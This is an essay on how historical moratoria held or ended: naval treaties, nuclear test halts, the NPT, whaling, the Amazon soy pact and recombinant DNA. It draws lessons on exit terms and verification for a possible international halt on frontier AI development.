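The Washington treaty limited the United States and the British Empire to 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. Japan accepted a battle fleet 60% the size of either main rival's. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, its chief delegate, the navy minister Tomosaburō Katō, saw an advantage in this because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too. To compensate Japan, the United States, the British Empire and Japan also promised not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan.

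The treaty made clear when, how and by whose decision its limits could end, but didn't specify what would make unlimited building acceptable again. It would run until 31 December 1936, and then until two years after any party gave notice. One party's notice would end it for all five, and they would have to meet within a year of receiving it. A party that thought its security had changed could request a conference at any time, and the US had to arrange another after eight years to consider new technology.

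Admirals and shipbuilders bore most of the burden. Governments saved money, and finance ministers slashed defence budgets, according to a 2010 history from the U.S. Naval Institute. An AI halt would start from a weaker position, because governments would have to give up growth they were counting on.

The Washington Treaty was losing legitimacy in the Japanese navy long before compliance declined. The parties scrapped their ships as promised, but Vice Admiral Kanji Katō, who had declared at the conference that "war with America starts today", built up a faction in the navy that demanded at least 70% of American strength. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace how this opposition grew during the 1920s behind an appearance of calm.

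Competition also moved to ships that the treaty did not limit in number, especially cruisers. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, regards this as typical of arms control. A compute cap could similarly lead developers to compete on better algorithms.

The 1930 treaty also limited cruisers, and it brought the Japanese dispute into the open. Japan obtained about 70% of American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but only about 60% in heavy cruisers. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* recounts that when the government overruled the navy's general staff, the staff accused it of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces. Prime Minister Hamaguchi won ratification, but a gunman shot him six weeks later and he died the following year. Katō's allies then gradually pushed the treaty's supporters out of influential posts.

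By 1934 Japan wanted the same upper limit for all three navies. In a note to Washington, Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, explained that his government wanted to end the "ratio system". It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, so that nobody would appear to be the one breaking up the treaty, but they had refused. Japan gave notice alone on 29 December 1934, two days before the last date on which it could end the treaty in 1936. (Finke puts the notice at the end of a 24-year period, but the treaty was less than 13 years old.)

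Japan's withdrawal was lawful. Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, acknowledged that any nation may decline to renew a treaty and noted that two years remained for negotiation. He thought nations should have equal security, which did not require equal fleets because their defensive needs differed. Japanese officers saw this argument as a justification for keeping their navy in third place.

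The two years did not save the treaty. Grew (1934), the American ambassador in Tokyo, guessed in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that Japan would seek a compromise. He noted that the armed forces already took about 47% of the national budget and doubted that the country could afford to match the American fleet. But the Japanese delegates walked out of the last conference in January 1936. Britain started building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaty expired. Japan began the *Yamato* that November, at nearly twice the treaty's 35,000-ton limit for a single ship. Its designers had been working on the class since 1934. Finke fears that AI developers would prepare for a sprint in the same way.

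Resentment of the ratio was there from the start, yet the treaty held for more than a decade, so resentment can't fully explain the collapse. Until the end of 1931, all but one of the Japanese cabinets had cooperated with the US under the Washington agreements, according to JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*. By 1934, the army had conquered Manchuria and Japan had announced that it would leave the League of Nations. Governments had also begun to see military spending as a way out of the Depression, so restraint no longer looked like a saving. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, argues that leaving made strategic sense for the navy, and that long-standing faults in Japan's political system let the navy impose its view on the government.

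Opponents had a simple grievance in the fixed ratio, and these changes gave them the power to act on it. An AI halt that kept China a fixed distance behind the US could last for years despite Chinese resentment, then become fragile after a change of government.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

By 1958, people around the world were worried about radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. In March the Soviet Union, which had just completed a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once talks on a permanent ban began. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing after two last Soviet tests in early November.

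The US offered to extend its halt on nuclear testing a year at a time if the Soviet Union also refrained, an inspection system was coming into operation and the parties were making progress on other arms control. The Soviet Union, restating its promise in August 1959, said only that it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. Weapons laboratories bore most of the burden because they could not test new designs, while everyone benefited from less fallout.

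The moratorium first showed signs of weakening when the American commitment reached the end of its term. Negotiators had not agreed on inspections, and on 29 December 1959 Eisenhower declared that the US considered itself free to resume testing but would announce any decision to resume in advance. From then on, the American halt had no end date or exit condition, and the US was firmly committed only to giving advance notice.

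France had never joined the halt. It tested its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The Soviet government warned that French tests could force it to resume its own. It had promised not to test unless "the Western powers" did. France was an American ally, but nobody had the authority to decide whether the promise covered French tests.

The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, that it would resume nuclear testing, and it carried out the first test on 1 September. By early November it had conducted more than 50 tests, including the most powerful explosion humans have ever made. The US resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet test, but took until the following April to resume atmospheric tests.

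A series that large required preparation. In his *Memoirs* (1990), Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalls that Khrushchev told the weapons scientists on 10 July 1961 that tests would resume in the autumn. Soviet diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva at the time. The decision therefore came at least seven weeks before the first test, though his account does not establish when technical preparations began.

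American scientists had kept working too. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (1987), a Los Alamos report by Robert Thorn and Donald Westervelt, describes 35 experiments during the moratorium in which nuclear reactions released less energy than half a kilogram of TNT. The US did not count these as weapons tests.

In a broadcast in March 1962, President Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of secretly preparing nuclear tests and vowed never again to offer an "uninspected moratorium". He said the US could not have stayed ready to test because a free society can't keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that may never happen. A country that observes a halt sincerely may therefore take longer to restart than one that expects it to end. In Gan's model, such a delay makes an AI pause unsustainable sooner.

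Kennedy's emphasis on inspection was only partly justified. Russia's later official list of Soviet tests contains none between November 1958 and September 1961, so the Soviet Union apparently didn't use the lack of inspectors to test in secret. Inspectors looking for underground explosions would also have missed scientists preparing devices in a laboratory.

Disagreement over inspection undermined the moratorium by preventing a treaty. The US and Britain wanted up to 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept only three. In 1961 it also demanded that a Western, a Soviet and a neutral official run the control organisation jointly, which would have given each of them a veto.

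A firm end date would probably not have saved the moratorium either. It had one at first, and when the date passed without agreement, the American commitment weakened. A notice period might have helped more. If the Soviet Union had been required to give six months' notice, the US could have prepared its own tests, and both sides would have had time to negotiate over the French ones.

In 1963 the parties settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests, the main reason for the inspection dispute. The treaty has no end date, lets a party withdraw on three months' notice, and is still in force. As Hall (2026) points out in *30 years later*, it reduced fallout more than it slowed the arms race, since the nuclear powers kept developing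 new weapons through underground tests.

### Removing a review date from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not break down, but in 1995 its members removed the date on which it could have lapsed. The treaty entered into force in 1970 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. States without these weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Like the naval treaty, the NPT fixed an unequal ranking of states, and most of its duties fell on those without nuclear weapons. Its initial term was 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

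Indonesia and several other non-aligned states wanted successive 25-year periods. Each renewal would have let them ask what the nuclear powers had done to disarm, and withhold their consent if they were unsatisfied. They argued that an indefinite extension would give away their only leverage.

The conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, but it also adopted a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The principles included a target date of 1996 for a complete ban on nuclear tests. Hall reports that the test-ban talks made serious progress only after the extension, and the United Nations adopted the test-ban treaty in September 1996. The approaching deadline for the extension decision had therefore given the weaker states some bargaining power that they could use only once.

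Later events partly support the complaint. The Middle East zone does not exist, and the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 failed to agree on a final document. In 2017, frustrated states negotiated a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether. Finke counts 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons.

But these states stayed in the NPT, which still has about 190 members. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, which many members do not recognise as valid. The world's nuclear stockpile has also shrunk by more than half since 1995, mainly because the US and Russia retired Cold War weapons. Relations between those two countries probably influenced disarmament more than a renewal vote would have.

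Threatening to let the treaty lapse was also not very credible, because the states making the threat would then have had neighbours free to build the bomb. A country that an AI halt kept in second place could make the threat more credibly, because it might want to resume development anyway. Its rivals would then have more reason to offer concessions before each renewal, but also more reason to fear that the halt would end.

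### Thirty years without nuclear tests

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in October 1990, Britain in 1991 and the US in 1992, and each stopped by its own decision. In a 2024 commentary for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, Simon Cleobury describes such moratoria as politically but not legally binding, and says the test halts helped create the right conditions for negotiating a permanent ban. Those negotiations produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has 188 signatories. According to Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026), the treaty is not in force because the US and China, among others, have not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it.

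The halt in nuclear testing has survived several breaches and tests by countries outside it. Hall includes France among the countries that have refrained since 1992, but France resumed testing in September 1995 and carried out six tests before stopping for good in January 1996. China stopped in July 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The US and Russia did not respond with tests of their own, so the fifth step of the erosion argument, in which others follow the first defector, is not inevitable.

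The halt probably lasted in part because it required little sacrifice. The US and Russia had already carried out more than 1,700 tests between them, and they can maintain their arsenals with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. It also helped that tests can be detected. The test-ban treaty is not in force, but the organisation set up for it runs a worldwide monitoring network that detected all six North Korean tests.

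*Experts* (Losey, 2025) quotes specialists who expect that if the US resumed full nuclear tests, other countries would do the same and could catch up in nuclear knowledge. The testing halt therefore benefits the country that has tested most, and critics suspect that an AI pause would also benefit the leader. China has nevertheless kept to the halt for thirty years after only about 45 tests. A halt that favours the leader can evidently last if the followers do not badly need what they are giving up.

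Contrary to the erosion argument, Cleobury also argues that a moratorium gains value the longer states observe it, because refraining becomes an international norm and breaking it becomes more politically damaging. That norm now faces its most serious challenge in decades. Russia revoked its ratification of the test-ban treaty in November 2023, though it promised not to test unless the US did. In 2025 President Trump said he intended to resume American testing, alleging that Russia and China were testing in secret, which both deny. In an interview with Kommersant, Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation, warned of a "domino effect" if any major power resumed testing (*Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*).

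The halt was still in place in mid-November 2026. Comănescu reports that Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency urged nuclear-armed states to respect their moratoria but called it "too optimistic" to rule out new tests.

### Russia's missile halt

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The US withdrew in August 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a missile that violated the limit. Russia denied this. It promised not to deploy missiles of these ranges in any region unless the US did so first, and invited NATO countries to make a similar commitment to avoid a new missile race.

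NATO considered the offer dishonest because it believed Russia already had such missiles in place. Russia, if it was keeping its promise, was forgoing new deployments, but NATO would have had to leave the alleged violation unanswered if it accepted. The suspicion that the halt would freeze Russia's advantage therefore prevented it from becoming mutual.

In November 2024 Russia fired an intermediate-range ballistic missile at the Dnipro region of Ukraine. According to the RSIS commentary, the strike might not have happened if Washington had agreed to a shared moratorium. That seems optimistic, because Russia was already at war and was partly responding to Ukrainian missile attacks on its territory.

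On 4 August 2025, Russia's foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its promise not to deploy ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. It cited American launchers in Asia and Europe, including one that had arrived in the Philippines for an exercise in 2024 and stayed. In December 2025, Russia announced that Oreshnik missiles, the type it had fired at Dnipro, had gone on duty in Belarus. The halt on nuclear tests remains in place.

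Russia made both promises, on nuclear testing and missile deployment, conditional on American restraint, but the condition on testing was clearer. Instruments can record a nuclear test, but people can disagree about whether a launcher on an extended exercise counts as deployed, and no neutral body was responsible for deciding. The war in Ukraine may have contributed more than the vague wording to Russia's decision to end its missile moratorium, though the wording made that decision easier to justify.

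### What carries over to training runs

Warships and missiles are easier to count than training runs. The naval powers had to report when they began each replacement ship, and a battleship then took about four years to build. This gave rivals far longer to respond than the roughly seven months that Gan's main example requires. A training run may take only a few months, in a data centre that looks much the same when it is serving customers.

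Because of this difference, the historical cases may overstate how openly governments would leave an AI moratorium. Japan, the Soviet Union and Russia all announced they were ending their halts, perhaps because they could not have hidden new battleships or large atmospheric explosions for long. A government that believed it could hide a training run would have less reason to announce its exit.

A treaty that limits what a weapon can do may lead to disputes even when both sides know the weapon exists. In January 2019, Russia displayed its 9M729 missile and claimed a range of 480 kilometres, just under the INF Treaty's 500-kilometre limit, but the US did not believe the claim. AI inspectors would face a similar problem if a treaty limited what models could do, since a developer might hide some of a model's abilities. A limit on compute would avoid this problem, though it has other weaknesses.

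The closest parallel with AI is preparation. Japanese designers planned the *Yamato* and Soviet scientists readied their bombs while the limits still applied, without breaking them. An AI company could likewise collect data, improve its algorithms and write the code for its next model without starting a forbidden run. Scher and colleagues would restrict some of this research, but inspectors would find this work much harder to observe than a shipyard.

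Exit terms affected how these halts ended more than whether they ended. Japan's rivals had two years' warning and spent part of it planning their own ships, whereas the Soviet announcement in 1961 gave the US only a couple of days. For AI, even a long notice period would offer little protection if a party could prepare freely during it. On Gan's figures, a secret programme could reach the frozen frontier well before a two-year notice expired.

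## Commercial moratoria that broke down: whaling and Amazon soy

An AI halt would directly reduce private companies' profits, which the naval and nuclear halts did only indirectly. Two commercial moratoria are more similar in this respect. In the 1980s governments stopped commercial whaling, and in 2006 grain traders agreed not to buy soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon. Both moratoria began with a review or expiry date and then became open-ended. The whaling moratorium has lasted, but the three countries most attached to whaling each found a lawful way around it. The soy moratorium collapsed in January 2026.

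### Zero catches, with a review by 1990

Whalers killed nearly 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, according to *Emptying the Oceans* (2014) by Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko. Governments created the International Whaling Commission (IWC) under a 1946 convention to conserve whales for the sake of an orderly whaling industry, but for decades its catch limits were far too high.

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission set catch limits for all commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions. Changing the limits takes three-quarters of the votes cast for or against, so the motion passed with one vote to spare. Members promised to keep the decision under review, based on the best scientific advice. By 1990 at the latest, they would carry out a comprehensive assessment of its effects on whale stocks and "consider modification"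 of the zero limits.

These exit terms were better than those in most proposals for an AI halt, because they named a date, a kind of evidence and a body to decide. But members had promised only to consider a change, and the text didn't specify how many whales would be enough to allow whaling again. If members couldn't agree, the catch limits stayed at zero. Raising them would again take three-quarters of the votes, so slightly more than a quarter could keep the halt in place indefinitely.

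### An exit condition met but not honoured

The IWC's Scientific Committee did its part, a little late, by developing a formula for safe catches called the Revised Management Procedure. The formula needs only a record of past catches and regular surveys of the whale population. The committee tested competing formulas in simulations of a century of whaling, in which surveys could be biased, whalers could under-report their catches and the environment could get worse. The winning formula allows no hunting of any stock below 54% of its original size, and it lowers the catch limit if nobody has surveyed the stock for too long.

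In 1993 the commission declined to adopt the formula. Philip Hammond, who chaired the Scientific Committee, resigned, asking what the point of the committee was if the commission treated its unanimous advice with contempt. Members accepted the formula a year later but wouldn't use it until they had also agreed on an inspection system.

Governments never agreed on the system. They argued about who would pay for observers on the ships, whether to keep a DNA register of whale meat, and whether the moratorium would end once the system was in place. Some would not promise to end it. In 2006 the commission acknowledged that the talks had reached an impasse.

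By then many members no longer wanted to manage whaling at all. Any state can join the IWC, and membership more than doubled between the early 1970s and 1982, largely because countries with no whaling industry joined. Some former whaling countries changed their minds too. Australia closed its last whaling station in 1978 and opposed whaling everywhere a year later. In 1994 members made the Southern Ocean a sanctuary, where commercial whaling is illegal however many whales there are. In 2018 they voted 40 to 27 for a declaration that described commercial whaling as no longer necessary.

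Supporters of whaling also recruited allies. Critics accused Japan of using development aid to win the votes of small Caribbean, Pacific and African states, and in 2006 a majority of one passed a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. But supporters of whaling have never come close to the three-quarters majority they would need to lift it.

An exit condition is met but not honoured when the parties get what they said they were waiting for, but enough of them keep the halt going for another reason. The whaling condition was met in substance but not to the letter, since members had their safe catch formula but no inspectors. A more precise scientific condition would not have helped much, because the formula was already precise. The halt continued because the people deciding had changed, and the rules let a minority of them block the exit. Governments that came to value an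 AI halt for protecting jobs or holding back a rival could block its exit in the same way, by asking for another layer of inspection.

### Three ways around the ban

Under the whaling convention, a country that objects to a new limit within 90 days is not bound by it. Norway objected to the moratorium in 1982. It still stopped commercial whaling after the 1987 season, but resumed in 1993 under its own quotas. Between 2017 and 2024, its whalers caught roughly 400 to 600 minke whales a year, well below those quotas.

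Iceland's parliament decided by a single vote not to object to the moratorium, which later governments regretted. Iceland left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation exempting it from the moratorium. Several members refused to recognise the reservation. Iceland promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while the inspection talks were making progress. The talks stalled, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling in October 2006. Its whalers killed 148 fin whales in 2022, 24 in 2023 and none in 2024 or 2025.

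Japan objected too, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to shut Japanese boats out of American fishing grounds. The boats lost that access within a few years anyway. Japan then relied on a clause that lets countries kill whales for research. In the 2005/06 Antarctic season it killed 853 minke whales and 10 fin whales, and the meat went on sale. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled by twelve votes to four that this programme was not "for purposes of scientific research", and Japan replaced it with a smaller one.

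In September 2018 Japan asked the IWC to allow some commercial catches and loosen its voting rules. The proposal lost by 41 votes to 27. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December, left the IWC on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

Japan killed fewer whales after leaving the International Whaling Commission. Its last research permits had allowed up to 637 a year, more than half of them in the Antarctic. It gave up the Antarctic hunt when it left, and in 2023 its commercial whalers caught 294. Leaving may therefore have been partly a dignified way to end an expensive and unpopular programme, rather than purely a protest against a moratorium with no exit terms.

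### Bad faith or caution

The whaling countries complain that they accepted a pause for scientific reasons, and that it became a ban no scientific evidence could lift. When Japan announced its departure, its chief cabinet secretary, Yoshihide Suga, said that countries interested only in protecting whales had shown no willingness to compromise.

Defenders of the moratorium are legally correct that governments promised only to consider lifting it, but that kind of answer makes countries regret signing. Their stronger argument is about the need for inspection. In 1994 the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov revealed in *Nature* that Soviet fleets had falsified their catch records for decades, and later research put the unreported catch at about 180,000 whales. Even the best catch formula is useless if whalers lie about what they catch. Still, governments that opposed all whaling had no reason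 to want the inspection talks to succeed, so it's hard to tell how much of the delay was due to caution.

They also say that the moratorium has worked. Zerbini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that humpbacks in the western South Atlantic had grown from about 450 in the 1950s to nearly 25,000, or 93% of their original number. Much of this recovery is due to earlier bans, because the IWC had protected humpbacks since the 1960s. The recovery is mixed evidence about bad faith, because it shows that restraint was useful but also strengthens the whalers' case that some hunting would now be safe.

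Finally, most countries still comply. The three whaling countries killed about 825 whales commercially in 2023, compared with more than 10,000 a year worldwide around 1982. But most members had little to give up. Britain and the United States had stopped whaling years before the vote. Demand has collapsed even where whaling continues, and Japan's supply of whale meat fell from over 230,000 tonnes in 1962 to around 2,000 tonnes a year in recent years. Downs and his colleagues would call this a shallow agreement for nearly everyone who keeps it. The countries that wanted to hunt left or used an exception, and weak demand did much to keep their catches small.

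Whaling therefore supports one part of the erosion argument well, that a halt can lose legitimacy with the people it binds when they stop believing it will ever end. It is much weaker evidence that others will follow the first defector, because Norway has hunted openly since 1993 without starting a new whaling race. That example may not carry over to AI, since the market for whaling was dying and a company that resumed training frontier AI would be entering a growing one.

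### The soy traders' agreement

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking three American grain traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the destruction of millions of hectares of Amazon forest. By July two Brazilian trade associations, Abiove for the vegetable oil industry and Anec for grain exporters, had announced a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared land. Their members handled about 90% of the soy grown in the Amazon. The traders renewed the ban every year or two until 2016, when they extended it indefinitely (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020, *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*).

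*The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) says that under the exit condition adopted in 2016, the pact would last until the wider system of forest governance was good enough. *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur deforestation* (Associated Press, 2026) says it would last until members agreed that they no longer needed it. In either version, the parties had to agree that the condition had been met, and the pact would continue if they didn't.

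A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies policed the pact. Each year it commissioned satellite maps of soy fields, compared them with government deforestation data, and used the public land register to identify the owners of farms that broke the pact. Traders had to check their suppliers against this list. By the time of Heilmayr and colleagues' study, the group had found only 64,316 hectares planted in violation, or 1.4% of the soy grown in the Amazon.

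### What the pact did for the forest

Before the moratorium, 30% of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest, compared with about 1% afterwards, according to research described in Mongabay's *Brazil's soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation* (2015). This comparison doesn't show how much of the drop the moratorium caused, because the Brazilian government was cracking down on deforestation in the same years.

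Heilmayr and colleagues isolated the pact's effect with two comparisons. Within the Amazon, the yearly rate of deforestation fell by 0.98 percentage points more on land suitable for soy than on other land. Because something else might have caused this, such as a change in the soy market, they made the same comparison in the Cerrado, a neighbouring savanna where the pact didn't apply. The difference there was only 0.42 points. Using a model that combined both comparisons, they estimated that the pact reduced the yearly rate by 0.66 points, with a margin of error of 0.32. That is about 35% less deforestation in the places at risk from soy, or 18,000 square kilometres of forest saved over ten years, give or take 9,000.

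The pact reduced deforestation only where someone could catch offenders. In the state of Mato Grosso, deforestation fell by 1.53 percentage points where the working group monitored the land and the owner had registered it, but did not fall detectably where neither was true. Public policy also reduced deforestation more than the pact did. The pact accounts for about a quarter of the fall in deforestation on soy land between 2002 and 2016, and the decline had begun before the pact existed.

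In a study that farm groups submitted to the Supreme Court, a Brazilian competition institute claims that the pact did not reduce deforestation at all. Specialists interviewed for Repórter Brasil's *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026) said the study's methods were flawed. Some evidence supports the concern that the pact merely pushed farmers into the Cerrado, but Rausch and colleagues conclude that its benefits were large even after allowing for this.

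### A complaint from people who never signed

Brazilian law lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their property. Under the moratorium, member companies refused to buy soy grown on land cleared after July 2008, even if the owner had every permit. Farmers objected that a few foreign companies and campaigners had set a stricter rule than Brazilian law. The farmers had no vote on the pact and few other customers, since its members bought nearly all the soy in the region.

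The burden seems to have been small for existing soy farmers. Rausch and colleagues found that these farmers could have expanded by nearly 20% on land they had already cleared, and that farms covered by the pact received about the same prices as farms just outside it. Only about 739,000 hectares of suitable land had been legally cleared since 2008, mostly on properties that grew no soy. Rausch and colleagues suspect that much of the opposition came from people hoping to profit from clearing new land. Farmers have some reason to be wary of these findings, because the Swiss branch of the conservation group WWF helped fund the research, one of the lead authors works for WWF in Brazil, and WWF-Brazil took part in the court case in support of the pact. But even a small burden can cause resentment if the people who bear it think nobody had the right to impose it.

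Farm groups took this grievance to Brazil's competition authority, CADE, arguing that the pact was a collective boycott by buyers. In August 2025, according to Lefosse's *Soy Moratorium* (2026), CADE's investigators opened a case against Abiove, Anec and about 30 companies, and ordered them to suspend the moratorium or pay 250,000 reais a day. A federal court blocked the order a few days later, and in November a Supreme Court judge, Flávio Dino, suspended every case about the pact until the full court could rule.

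The charge has some logic, because competing companies had agreed on whom not to buy from, and the pact worked because they all took part. A trader acting alone would have lost suppliers to its rivals and saved little forest. Competition law raises a similar doubt about AI companies that agree to slow down together. *Reviver a Moratória da Soja* (De Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner, 2026) replies that attacking such agreements signals to companies that protecting the environment is the state's job alone.

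### The tax law that ended it

Mato Grosso, which grows more soy than any other Brazilian state, passed a law in 2024 denying tax breaks and public land to companies whose buying rules go beyond what environmental law requires. The law's declared aim was to end the moratorium, according to *Inicial ADI 7774* (2025), the petition challenging it. Dino suspended the law in December 2024, but in April 2025 he allowed its main restriction on tax breaks to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT* (Fachin, 2025).

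The traders therefore had eight months to prepare. The head of the Mato Grosso soy growers' association told the Associated Press that the state estimated the tax breaks at about 4 billion reais a year (roughly $740 million). His association set up its own system for reporting companies that still applied the moratorium's rules, so that the state could take away their benefits, according to O Povo's *Exportadores de soja deixam acordo sobre desmatamento na Amazônia* (2026).

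On 5 January, Abiove announced that it was leaving the pact. In its *Nota à Imprensa* (2026), it said the pact had "fulfilled its historic role" and that it was confident Brazilian law would protect the forest. This was close to claiming that the exit condition of 2016 had been met. The environmental groups in the pact had not agreed to that, and in Greenpeace's *Comunicado conjunto de organizações da sociedade civil sobre a Moratória da Soja* (2026) they called the departure a unilateral breach. They added that no law obliged anyone to leave and that the companies had traded forest for tax breaks.

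Individual traders could have stayed and given up the tax breaks, but they would have paid more tax than their competitors, who could also buy the soy they refused. By July, the pact's website no longer listed any companies, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026). Leaving may also have helped the traders in the cartel case. A source at CADE told Estado de Minas that it strengthened the argument that the practice under investigation had stopped (*Agro vê pá de cal na Moratória da Soja*, 2026).

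The Supreme Court ruled on 12 August 2026 that the moratorium was constitutional, but that states may refuse tax breaks to companies that follow it. The ruling came seven months too late to have much effect. TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja* quotes Dino's reasoning that anyone may adopt a stricter buying policy, but states can set conditions on the tax benefits they grant. CADE dropped the cartel case in September and closed it permanently on 7 October, without deciding whether the moratorium was a cartel.

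The traders thus won the legal argument about collusion but showed no sign of rejoining the moratorium. *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* (Sá Pessoa, 2026) noted that Abiove spoke of the pact in the past tense after the ruling, and the Mato Grosso growers promised to fight any attempt to recreate it. On 30 November, *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni, 2026) still treated the pact as abandoned.

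### Politics, money or the missing end date

Changes in national politics alone can't explain when the traders left the pact. They stayed while opposition to it grew under President Bolsonaro, who weakened environmental protection between 2019 and 2022. They left under President Lula, even though his government supported the pact and asked the Supreme Court to keep the Mato Grosso law suspended. The opposition that mattered came from the state government, which could withhold tax breaks.

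Soy prices don't explain the departures well either. A fall in prices or profits might have made traders keener to keep their tax breaks, but it would hardly explain why so many left in the days after the law took effect. Weaker pressure from customers may have contributed. Fear of boycotts had brought the traders into the pact, and by 2026 the European Union had weakened and delayed its law against importing goods from deforested land. If European buyers had been as insistent as in 2006, some companies might have found it worth paying the extra tax.

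Compliance with the pact stayed high until it broke, even as farmers' resentment grew, because the farmers were not the ones who had to comply. In the numbered version of the erosion argument, those who observe the halt slowly tire of it. Here, outsiders deliberately and suddenly made it more expensive to observe. Outsiders could do the same to a voluntary AI pause. For example, a government could give cheap electricity or public contracts only to developers who refused to take part.

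The missing end date probably mattered less for soy than for whaling. Farmers objected to a rule stricter than the law, and they would have objected to a ten-year version too. Regular renewals might have given them a chance to bargain, but the traders had kept renewing the pact for a decade without settling the complaint. The farmers had no say in the terms and no compensation for land they had cleared legally.

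It's too early to tell how the end of the pact has affected the forest. Satellites recorded 1,295 square kilometres of Amazon deforestation in the first half of 2026, 38% less than a year earlier, according to Mongabay's *Amazon deforestation falls to 10-year low in first half of 2026* (2026). The growers told the Supreme Court that this disproved the predictions of disaster, while Abiove told it that the same figures showed the pact's lasting benefits. The figures are weak evidence for either claim, because they cover only six months and the federal government was also fighting deforestation during that time. Rausch and colleagues expect the end of the pact to cause 1.4 million hectares of extra clearing over ten years, with a margin of error of about half that. This averages 1,400 square kilometres a year, which should eventually be visible in the satellite data.

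A planned ending could also have made the soy moratorium less effective. Its ban on soy from land cleared after 2008 had no expiry date, which made such land less valuable to speculators. If speculators had expected the ban to lapse in 2030, they could have cleared forest in 2025 and grazed cattle on it until then. Finke fears AI developers would prepare for the end of a halt in much the same way. For the same reason, Rausch and colleagues oppose a proposal to revive the pact with a cut-off date of 2020, which would lead landowners to expect further amnesties. The traders had already moved the date once, from 2006 to 2008, to match Brazil's new forest law.

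## Moratoria that were lifted in order or renewed on schedule

Failed moratoria alone can't show how often moratoria fail, so this section covers ones that were lifted in order or renewed on schedule. Three moratoria in biology ended with rules that let the work resume. Switzerland has renewed its ban on growing genetically modified crops five times. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) kept a moratorium on digital customs duties in place for most of 28 years, until they failed to agree on another renewal in March 2026.

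### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing together DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of work. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside cells.

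The letter asked scientists to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading, which is hardly more precise than "until it is safe". But it also called for an international meeting early in 1975 and asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, to write guidelines. So scientists knew roughly who would reconsider the halt and when.

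About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They sorted recombinant DNA experiments by estimated danger and matched each class to a set of precautions, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. For riskier work they also wanted bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. Most research could resume under these provisional rules, although the meeting hadn't established that the technique was safe. A few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens, remained off limits. In June 1976 the NIH turned the scheme into conditions for its grants. It relaxed them in stages from 1978, as researchers gained experience without an accident.

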